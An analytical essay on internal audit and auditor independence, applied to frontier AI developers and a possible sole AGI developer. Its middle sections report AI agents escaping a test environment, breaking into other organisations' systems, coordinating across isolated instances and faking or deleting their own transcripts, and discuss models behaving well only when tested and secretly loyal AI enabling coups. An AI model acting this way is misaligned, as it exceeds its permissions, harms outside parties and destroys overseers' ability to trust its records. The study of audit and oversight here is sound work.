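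Directors have a reason to describe themselves as diligent, so it helps to hear from people outside the board. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced external auditors. The auditors thought that audit committees had become much more active, knowledgeable and powerful since the act. But many said that management still had the most influence over hiring and dismissing the external auditor, and that committees were often passive when auditors and managers disagreed about the accounts.

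Section 301 gives both tasks to the committee. The auditors' answers suggest that the law gave the committee the formal decision but left much of the influence with management. That is plausible, because the finance chief works with the accounting firm all year and the committee may meet only every few weeks. But thirty interviews cannot show how common the problem is, and they took place when the rules were only a few years old.

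### Friends, and directors chosen by the chief executive

A committee that improves routine accounting might still fail to check a powerful chief executive. *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) addressed this more directly than Klein. Companies whose audit committees were independent and had financial expertise made fewer restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published, but this association disappeared when the chief executive was involved in choosing directors.

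The finding is an association, and companies that let the chief executive pick the board may have other weaknesses that lead to bad accounts. The finding fits with Shivdasani and Yermack's *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, which found that such companies appointed fewer independent directors and more with conflicts of interest. Their share prices also rose less when they announced an independent director, perhaps because investors doubted that the new director would do much to check management.

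The exchanges' rules now generally keep chief executives off the committees that nominate directors, but chief executives can still influence the choice in other ways. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) cites two sets of interviews conducted after the act. In one, 73 percent of directors said that chief executives influenced the selection of audit committee members. In the other, 53 percent said that chief executives significantly influenced the nomination of new directors. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues interviewed directors and heads of internal audit, and they also list heavy involvement by the chief executive among the obstacles facing boards' governance committees.

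Bedford and colleagues then tested whether this influence affects who gets appointed. Using 21,039 annual observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017, they scored each chief executive's power based on formal position, share ownership, expertise, prestige and social ties to the nominating committee. Moving from a fairly weak chief executive (the 25th percentile) to a fairly powerful one (the 75th) reduced a company's chance of appointing an accounting expert to its audit committee by 23 percent.

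Because the average chance of such an appointment was 13 percent, that relative reduction amounts to about three percentage points. The effect on the kind of expert appointed may matter more, since companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to choose experienced, high-status experts with no social ties to the chief executive. When the experts on the committee were weaker on these measures, companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to use accounting discretion to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts.

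Bedford and colleagues tested the most obvious alternative explanation, that good experts refuse to work with domineering chief executives. They looked for signs of this, such as experts resigning more often or demanding higher pay, and found none. Their results are still correlations, because nobody can assign chief executives to companies at random. Ties to the nominating committee were an important part of the effect, which suggests that a chief executive can follow the rule against sitting on the committee and still influence its members informally.

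Friendship can also weaken the audit committee. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, examined American listed companies from 2004 to 2008, when all audit committee members already had to be independent. They treated belonging to the same club, leisure group or charity board as a sign of friendship. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2014), almost 40 percent of about 2,000 companies had audit committee members with social ties to the chief executive, and at those companies, on average, nearly half of the committee had such ties.

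Companies whose audit committees had friendship ties to management bought less work from their external auditors and showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Their auditors were less likely to report weak financial controls or to warn that the company might not survive. The study concluded that these committees offer "little to no monitoring at all" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2013).

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, which shows only that several indirect measures of oversight were worse. Membership of the same golf club is also an imperfect measure of friendship. But the errors probably hide some of the effect, since the researchers would have counted some strangers as friends and missed some real friendships.

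The more professional ties that Bruynseels and Cardinaels call "advice networks" did not seem to do any harm. This finding is useful for a field as small as AI, where most people qualified to judge a developer's work have probably met its leaders. A rule excluding everyone who had attended the same conferences would leave few candidates, and this study gives no reason to adopt one.

Companies may respond to a ban on one kind of tie by using another. Seoyoung Kim's doctoral dissertation (Emory University, 2009) found that some companies replaced audit committee members who had formal ties to the company with people who had social ties to the chief executive. These companies became more independent under the rules, though perhaps not in practice. Fracassi and Tate's *External Networking* found the same preference on boards as a whole, where powerful chief executives more often gained new directors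 they already knew.

### Controlled companies

At most large companies, even a powerful chief executive needs the support of other shareholders. At a controlled company, one person, group or parent company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, holds a majority of its votes because many of his shares carry ten votes each.

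The exchanges do not require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors, or to leave nominations and executive pay to independent directors. Rule 10A-3 has no such exemption, so a controlled company must still have a fully independent audit committee. The controlling shareholder cannot sit on the committee, but can elect and replace the board from which its members are chosen. A director of a parent company can also serve on the audit committee of its listed subsidiary if they meet the other conditions.

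Hollinger International, the newspaper company that owned the *Chicago Sun-Times*, is a well-documented example of an audit committee failing to check management. Its chairman and chief executive, Conrad Black, held a minority of the shares but controlled about 70 percent of the votes. The audit committee consisted of prominent outside directors, including a former governor of Illinois. In 2004, a special committee of the board reported that Black and his associates had taken about $400 million from the company over seven years, partly through management fees and other payments that the audit committee had approved. The special committee found that Black and his associates had misled the audit committee, but also that the audit committee's members had asked remarkably few questions.

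An investment firm that owned shares in Hollinger and did not depend on Black pressed for an investigation. The board then formed the special committee with new directors, and Black resigned as chief executive in November 2003. Two months later he used his votes to change the company's bylaws, abolishing another board committee and making it much harder for the board to act against him. A Delaware court struck down the changes.

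Hollinger's directors could therefore restrain a controlling shareholder, but only after an outsider had forced them to act, and they needed a court to keep their powers. Most of Black's payments came before Rule 10A-3 took effect, but the rule might not have helped much, because Black would still have chosen the committee.

We can learn little about this situation from large samples, because few companies have a founder with a majority of the votes, and studies of accruals are not designed to detect whether a committee can refuse that founder something he badly wants. In Klein's working paper, abnormal accruals were larger where the chief executive owned more shares, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. They were about 60 percent smaller where an outside shareholder with at least 5 percent of the company sat on the audit committee. Only 1.7 percent of the sample, or about 12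 observations, had such a member, so this figure could easily be a fluke. It makes sense, though, because a large outside shareholder has a financial reason to ask questions and does not owe the seat to the chief executive.

In a controlled American company, smaller shareholders usually lack the votes to elect anyone like that. Italian law requires listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for a candidate from a list put forward by minority shareholders. Most of these companies also have a separate board of statutory auditors to monitor management, and its chair must be someone the minority elected. A founder with 60 percent of the votes can therefore still choose most of the statutory auditors, but not their chair.

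## What an audit office at an AI developer would examine, and what exists now

When Schuett revised his paper in 2024, he found no public sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He acknowledged that some companies might have such arrangements under other names or keep them private.

### What internal audit could add

Much of Schuett's case concerns model evaluations, the tests a developer uses to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems. He gives four reasons to doubt the results. The developer may never have tested for a particular dangerous ability. A laboratory result may not predict what happens when the public uses the model. The people testing the model may be the ones who built it. And most tests record what a model does without explaining why, so they could miss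 a model that behaves well only during tests.

An auditor could look for missing tests by asking what other developers run, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. She could attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and could challenge a convenient interpretation. If her office had the technical skill, it could run its own tests for deception.

She could also check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which sets out the protections a model needs at each level of ability. In 2024 the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included commitments to pause if the protections fell short. A pause would be very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the protections are good enough. A developer can also rewrite its framework, so she would need to compare each decision with the version in force when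 it was made.

Schuett suggests that internal audit could also take reports from whistleblowers, though he notes that this is not one of its usual jobs. He imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could tell the audit office, which would tell the board, and dangerous technical details would stay inside the company. This works only if the office is independent, because otherwise it might reveal the engineer's identity to management.

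Audits would slow some releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor might have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He argues that a delay can also be in the developer's interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an internal auditor would probably not have checked the chatbot's answers before a demonstration.

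The evidence for Schuett's case comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. That may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also expects the first developer with an internal audit function to get most of the good publicity, which gives a company a reason to set one up for show. He thinks governments will eventually need to regulate these companies and might require them to have internal audit.

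### A design for the office

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what such an office might look like. As in other companies, a chief audit executive reports to the board. Her plan of audits covers three levels:

- **The model:** whether tests for dangerous abilities are accurate, and whether filters block harmful answers when someone is trying to get around them.
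- **The systems around it:** who can use unreleased models, whether anyone would notice misuse, and how well the company protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Governance:** who decides to release a model, what they know when they decide, and whether they follow the company's rules.

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they go out of date fastest and don't show whether someone could steal the weights. Audits of the surrounding systems can show whether staff would notice an attack on the filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits cost the least and disrupt work the least, so management would probably like them best, but they can miss a great deal. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had not fixed a known software flaw that attackers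 then used.

The office could employ its own auditors, outsource all the work, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Staff auditors know how the company works in practice, and outsiders make the findings more credible. Auditors who come from the developer's safety team should wait before examining controls they helped design.

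To protect secrets, the company might let only its own auditors, or even just the chief audit executive, see the most sensitive material. The outside specialists would then have to rely on her account of the most important records. Management often decides a chief audit executive's pay, so relying on her would weaken the credibility the specialists were meant to provide.

Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major AI model release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two releases in a row. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance, examining models and fast-changing systems more often, and using automated checks where possible. When something unexpected comes up, a limited review can take six to eight weeks.

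### One audit, from plan to board

Suppose a developer's rules forbid staff to use a new model until the safety team has tested whether it can carry out cyberattacks. The audit office wants to know whether the team tested the model that staff actually use. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days for an audit of cyber tests, and the work might go like this:

1. **Planning:** The chief audit executive ranks a faulty test among the company's largest risks, and the board approves the audit.
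2. **Finding the models:** The auditor lists every model that staff can use. She works from access permissions and computing records, because the safety team's own list might be incomplete.
3. **Matching the files:** She calculates a digital fingerprint, called a hash, from the weights the team tested and another from the weights on the servers that staff use. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint.
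4. **Comparing the setup:** She compares the filters, instructions and tools attached to each version, since the same weights can be more dangerous with better tools.
5. **Repeating the test:** She reruns part of the test on the version in use.
6. **Interviews:** She asks the testers, the engineers and the manager who approved the model what they thought the team had tested.

The second step guards against what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor can correctly conclude that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.

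In this example, the fingerprints differ. That alone does not prove that anyone broke the rules, because engineers often compress a model so that it needs less computing power, and this also changes the fingerprint. But the auditor finds that the safety team tested a version saved on 1 March, and that engineers then trained it for nine more days. Since 12 March, staff have used the later version with a tool that lets it run programs, which the safety team did not include in its test. The interviews suggest an honest mistake, since staff have to confirm on the release checklist that the test is complete but not which version it covered.

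Managers may correct factual errors in the draft report but may not change its conclusions. For each finding, Gomez and colleagues' sample report lists a risk rating, the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and the person responsible. Here the auditor might recommend that the company test the current version and set its servers to block any model whose fingerprint does not match a completed test. The head of research might accept this and promise to finish by 30 April.

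The board still has to decide whether staff may use the model until then, because the auditor cannot order them to stop. In May she checks whether the servers block an untested model. Even if she repeated the test and found no dangerous ability, she should report the failure, because the same checklist could let a more dangerous model through next time.

### Logs, checkpoints and people

Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor needs into four types.

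| Type of information | Examples | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, policies | Who was responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Testing methods, system documentation | Whether a control could work as designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, watching staff at work | Whether people follow the procedure |
| Technical | Weights, test results, system logs | What a model can do, and which version is running |

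An auditor with only the policies would have found nothing wrong in the example, because the rule was sound. She needed saved versions of the model (checkpoints) and records of who was using which version. She also needed to calculate the fingerprints herself, since an engineer's note of what was running would have repeated the checklist's mistake.

The information most useful to auditors, such as the model's weights, is also the most dangerous to share, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters. One precaution is a "clean room", a set of isolated computers on which auditors can examine material but not copy it, while the company records what they do. A developer can also limit how much an outsider sees and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read the normally hidden reasoning of two models.

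A developer might still refuse access. Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should then offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses without a good reason, and that there should be a fair way to settle disputes. The stricter rule seems better, because otherwise a company could gain by withholding a bad test result.

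### METR at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 is a rare example of what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, after escaping a test environment and hacking through several other systems. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

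According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the whole episode lasted two months. The investigators had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

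OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but at 38 pages it is less detailed than METR's 91-page report. The public therefore has a thorough independent account of one week and must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the rest. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in, and METR published details that embarrassed the company. But the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realizing what they were doing. An audit office would investigate why, and the reasons probably have at least as much to do with OpenAI's staff and procedures as with the agents. A permanent office with a right to records could have examined the other weeks without waiting for OpenAI to invite it.

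### When the auditor needs the developer's AI

To read all 70,000 messages and files during their six days on site, each of the three investigators would have had to read almost 4,000 a day. They used AI models similar to the ones under investigation to help with the analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

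An auditor at an AI developer would often have more records than people could read, and the best tool for reading them might share the blind spots of the model she was examining. She could check some of the tool's work by reading a random sample of the records herself. She could also plant invented examples of misconduct among the records and count how many the tool missed.

Using another company's model would help because it might make different mistakes, but the auditor of a sole AGI developer would have no comparable model to use. She could choose an older, weaker system, which might miss something subtle, or the developer's latest system, which might be the one she was auditing. Using both and having a person read whatever they disagreed about would probably be best.

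The records might also be wrong. TechCentral.ie reports that the OpenAI agents found ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. An audit office therefore needs copies of important logs that neither the AI systems nor the managers under audit can change. Automated auditing alone does not solve this problem, because someone has to check the automated tools too. Gomez and colleagues call this a potential "infinite regress".

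### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI companies. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
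| AAL-2 | Months; internal documents, sample logs and interviews | Careless testing; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
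| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it depends heavily on what the company chose to tell her. At AAL-2, she would repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the models she examined were the ones in use. She could confirm this even without copies of the weights, by comparing statistical patterns in the models' answers.

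Even an AAL-2 audit is better at finding mistakes than lies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. The estimated costs are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so the main obstacles are technology, secrecy and a shortage of auditors.

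METR's investigation at OpenAI does not fit neatly into any of these levels. The team studied the agents' reasoning in detail but covered only one week of activity, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

An internal audit office could have the continuous access that AAL-3 requires years before any outsider gets it. It could not meet AAL-3's requirement that someone other than the audited company fund the audit. AAL-3 also requires an oversight body that receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself. A developer that wants both access and independence therefore has good reason to use both internal and outside auditors and to let each see the other's work.

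### Arrangements in 2026

At Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, a board committee oversees the internal auditors, as is normal for large listed companies. This does not show that the auditors check tests for dangerous AI abilities. Schuett found no internal audit function at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2024. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers went beyond narrow technical questions.

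OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that could receive an auditor's reports. In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee with authority to delay a model's release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Neither body is an audit office. A committee that can delay a release needs to know whether the safety tests were sound, and it will normally hear about them from the people who ran them. The Anthropic trust could be a useful outside body because it can change the board if the board protects a dishonest manager, but it would need its own source of information to know that this was happening.

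The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages severe risks properly. The results must go to the company's board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether that person is an internal auditor.

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It does not require an outside audit. Developers must also let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An employee could use this channel to report a skipped safety test, which the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints system would normally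 miss.

The broadest recent commitment by American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

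1. Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and outside auditors.

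Formally, this resembles an ordinary listed company's arrangement, and having the team report directly to a board committee is valuable. But the four commitments do not specify who appoints or dismisses the internal team, who sets its budget, or what records it may see. If the team fixes problems itself, it will later have to check its own work. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can choose the board from which the independent committee is drawn.

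The accord does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will write the rules for their own audits. They also accepted that it might make sense to make these steps law later. Until then, a developer could probably keep its promise about outside audits by hiring an evaluator for a few weeks at AAL-1, without letting anyone look for deliberate concealment.

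## Whether these models hold when there is only one developer

By writing a charter, a developer can quickly give its internal audit team a reporting line to the board. But a charter cannot supply an outsider who will object when management dismisses the head of that team. The argument against relying on existing models at a sole AGI developer runs as follows:

1. An internal auditor is safe only so far as an outside body will act when management removes the auditor.
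2. Every existing model relies on such a body: a legislature, regulators and shareholders, or member states.
3. A sole AGI developer could weaken each of these bodies. Governments might depend on it. It would have no rival for outsiders to compare it with, or to hire its auditors. And AI could replace staff whose refusal to cooperate would otherwise matter.
4. So a developer that copies the reporting line does not copy the protection.

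The conclusion matters most for findings that managers want to hide. Even an auditor with no protection could tell managers that a badly written checklist had let staff use an untested model, because most managers would want to know.

### Whether professional norms are enough

Perhaps an AGI developer needs only to hire auditors of good character, since some auditors do honest work even when nobody can protect them. René Rocque, the Department of Education's acting inspector general (IG), told House committees that the department was obstructing her office, although Trump could replace her and soon did. For four decades, custom protected most IGs from removal, and Devins and Lewis found little correlation between agencies' legal protection and their reputation for independence.

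But Rocque's professional standards did not keep her in the job long enough to finish her work, and the custom that protected IGs lasted only until a president ignored it in 2025. Norms also need support from outside the organization, such as other employers who might respect an accountant for refusing to change a finding. An auditor who refused to do so at a sole AGI developer would have no competitor to join.

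The first premise needs a qualification. The outside body may not have to act often, because managers only need to believe that it might. Congress held a hearing after Reagan dismissed IGs in 1981, and that hearing may have protected IGs under later presidents without Congress having to hold another.

### Who stands behind each auditor

| Audit office | Who could act if someone tried to remove the auditor | How a sole AGI developer could weaken them |
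|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Congress, through hearings, budgets and confirmations | Legislators might not want to delay a project they consider vital to national security |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress, which alone can remove GAO's head | Legislators might accept secrecy that keeps GAO away from the records |
| UN oversight office | The General Assembly, which must approve the removal | Member states might fear losing access to the developer's AI |
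| Internal audit in a company | The board, with support from shareholders, regulators and courts | Regulators might hesitate to punish the government's only supplier |

The board that protects a company's auditor is part of the company, but the board's power depends on outsiders. Hollinger's directors needed pressure from a shareholder and help from a court to restrain Conrad Black. If a chief executive could ignore shareholders and courts, the board could not protect the auditor.

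### Dependence, comparison and refusal

Governments already depend on AI companies to some extent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that governments regulate these companies while also relying on them for their own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. If a government ran its cyber defences on one company's AI and had no other supplier, it would hesitate to punish that company for mistreating an auditor.

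Investors might not help either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors who have bet so much on speed will not let developers slow down. This is probably too pessimistic, since investors also lose heavily if managers hide a serious fault. But investors have more reason to defend an auditor who finds theft than one whose finding would delay a release.

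A sole developer would have no rivals whose disclosures could prompt it to look for the same problems in its own models. This check worked in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

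Rivalry also makes it harder to withdraw a promise. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, outsiders at most AI companies can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. But while the two companies compete, if one ended its evaluators' access and the other did not, it would at least have to explain why.

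Employees can also pressure management, though they don't always side with the auditor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. They had defeated the board that was supposed to check him. Their threat was credible partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees of a sole AGI developer would have fewer places to go, and management might not need them.

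Research on seizures of power treats this as a central danger. Anyone trying to take power illegally has usually needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI able to do these people's work would remove that obstacle. It warns about AI systems openly loyal to a leader, systems secretly loyal to one person, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

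AI systems that are obedient or secretly loyal to someone could defeat an internal check. An engineer whose boss tells him to delete logs can refuse or tell the auditor, but an obedient AI system would do neither. A secret loyalty could also affect the AI tools the auditor uses to read the logs. Developers could instead build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, perhaps more dependably than frightened employees would. But management would normally decide what the systems must refuse, so someone independent would have to check both the rules and whether the systems follow them.

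*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a more extreme possibility. If AI development suddenly became very fast, the first organization to build AGI might become more powerful than any government. If that organization were a private company, its head could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them, and an auditor's reports to the board would then achieve nothing.

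Forethought presents this as speculative, and it may never happen. But a sole AGI developer could escape comparison with rivals, or make a government reluctant to act, with less power than that.

### What governments would still control

Forethought also makes the best argument that a private developer would remain under control. A company starts with far less hard power than its government, which can monitor the company and take it over by force. The government could also restrict the supply of chips and electricity the company needs.

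The government's control of chips, power and force is a good reason to doubt that a company could openly defy it, but an auditor's dismissal is a much smaller matter. A government is unlikely to seize a company for replacing its head of internal audit, especially if the company calls the change a reorganization. Officials also can't act until they know something is wrong, and the auditor might have been the person who would tell them. If the government owns the project, its control of these resources doesn't protect the auditor, who may need protection from the government itself.

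### Setting the protections early

Governments could instead establish the auditor's protections while the developer still has rivals from which they can buy AI. A dominant developer would be hard to restrain, so acting before one emerges seems the most promising reply to the argument.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies should start small. Without waiting for its competitors, a company could publish who has the power to stop an AI system and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. They examined 50 older safeguards, such as referees in sport and second signatures on documents, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. A list of well-known safeguards probably omits many similar rules that failed, so we cannot use it to estimate how often this approach works.

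Most developers have not started on internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven received 0 percent for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50 percent, for committing to an "independent internal audit". Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, received 25 percent for less specific promises of independent review. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 percent for board committees that oversee AI risk. The scores reflect what companies had documented, so some may do more in practice.

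A rule adopted early protects the auditor only if the developer cannot later repeal it on its own. The developer's ownership determines who could repeal the rule and which existing model fits best.

### A state project

A US state project would resemble a federal agency, so the natural model is an IG inside the project and GAO outside it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Department's IG could oversee the project if it took the form of a defence contract. But she doubts that office's technical expertise, so she recommends a specialized audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one for Afghanistan's reconstruction. A team separate from the people managing the risk of catastrophe would estimate that risk at each stage.

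Her design would send urgent reports of dangerous abilities to the audit team as well as to the project's leaders, so the auditors would not have to wait for a manager to tell them about a problem. The channel is modelled on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But she lists only the project's board, officials in the executive branch and two teams inside the project as recipients, not Congress.

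Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that auditors could sit on panels that resolve technical staff's safety objections. The auditors would be well qualified, but they would then have to audit decisions they had helped make.

The project's board would consist mainly of technical experts, and an act of Congress would give it binding authority over the riskiest steps. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its members, up to five, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can be from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas hers could forbid training a new AI model.

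Hastings-Woodhouse published her paper nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president could now probably dismiss the members of such a board at will, and a special inspector general might be as easy to dismiss as the inspectors general Trump removed in 2025. Her audit recommendations do not cover who could dismiss the auditors. She wants the project to have a plan for responding to an internal power grab, but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of scope.

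More reviewers inside the executive branch would not solve this. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies' use of AI in general, argues that internal audit is necessary but not sufficient, because auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review. It proposes further checks by IGs, GAO and an office within the White House budget office, but only GAO is outside the president's control.

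Congress also has to know enough about a project to defend its auditor. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. If a project were that secret, a president could dismiss its auditor before most legislators knew the auditor existed.

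### A private company

For a private AGI developer, the obvious model is a chief audit executive who reports to an independent audit committee. Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, proposes that such a company sell shares to people and governments around the world. In one version, the leading US company buys up its competitors, and the government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. The government would still set the safety rules and could halt development.

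Listing the company on a US exchange would help its auditor. Rule 10A-3 would require an independent audit committee with its own funding, and a chief executive might find it hard to win over shareholders in many countries. Bostrom also expects that the company and the government would each have enough power to limit the other. But he says little about internal checks beyond suggesting that the board could meet more often than usual and have "provisions for internal oversight".

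Some of his other suggestions could weaken the auditor. He describes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, which might go to founders. The number is only an illustration, but at that ratio a founder who held 0.1 percent of the company in such shares would have slightly more than half the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. The founder could replace the board that protected the auditor.

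Bostrom also suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission could waive some of its rules to make a listing more attractive, though he does not say which. Alternatively, he suggests, the company could list overseas. If it listed only in Bermuda, for instance, it would not have to follow Rule 10A-3.

Protecting investors also conflicts with protecting the auditor. Bostrom wants the US government to promise not to nationalize the company, so that foreigners can safely invest. By making that promise, the government would give up its most powerful threat against a company that silenced its auditor, though it could still forbid unsafe products.

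Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI develops very quickly, leaving much to the judgement of the people in charge. Those people would need closer checking than an audit committee that meets every few weeks can provide. He suggests the government could place representatives inside the company or create a board to monitor it continuously. The auditor could report to either, provided the government did not depend too heavily on the company.

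### An international consortium

If several countries built AGI together, they could copy the rules that protect the head of the UN's oversight office. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a consortium with nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. The consortium would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would agree not to train advanced models outside the project without its approval.

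Forethought expects the members to demand checks on one another because each would fear losing power. Some of the checks in its plan are physical. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. If the US government tried to seize the project, it might be unable to use the model.

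These checks would give outsiders much more power than they would have over a national project or a private company. But they are too drastic for an ordinary dispute about an auditor, and the draft treaty does not provide for an audit office. If the members added one without changing the voting rules, the United States could remove the auditor on its own, which no member state can do at the UN. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, which is enough for anything that the treaty does not list as a major decision. The list includes releasing a model and amending the treaty, but not appointing or dismissing an auditor.

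The United States might be able to make even major decisions alone under the draft treaty, which requires two-thirds of the votes for them. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or about 68 percent. Forethought's main proposal avoids this problem by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

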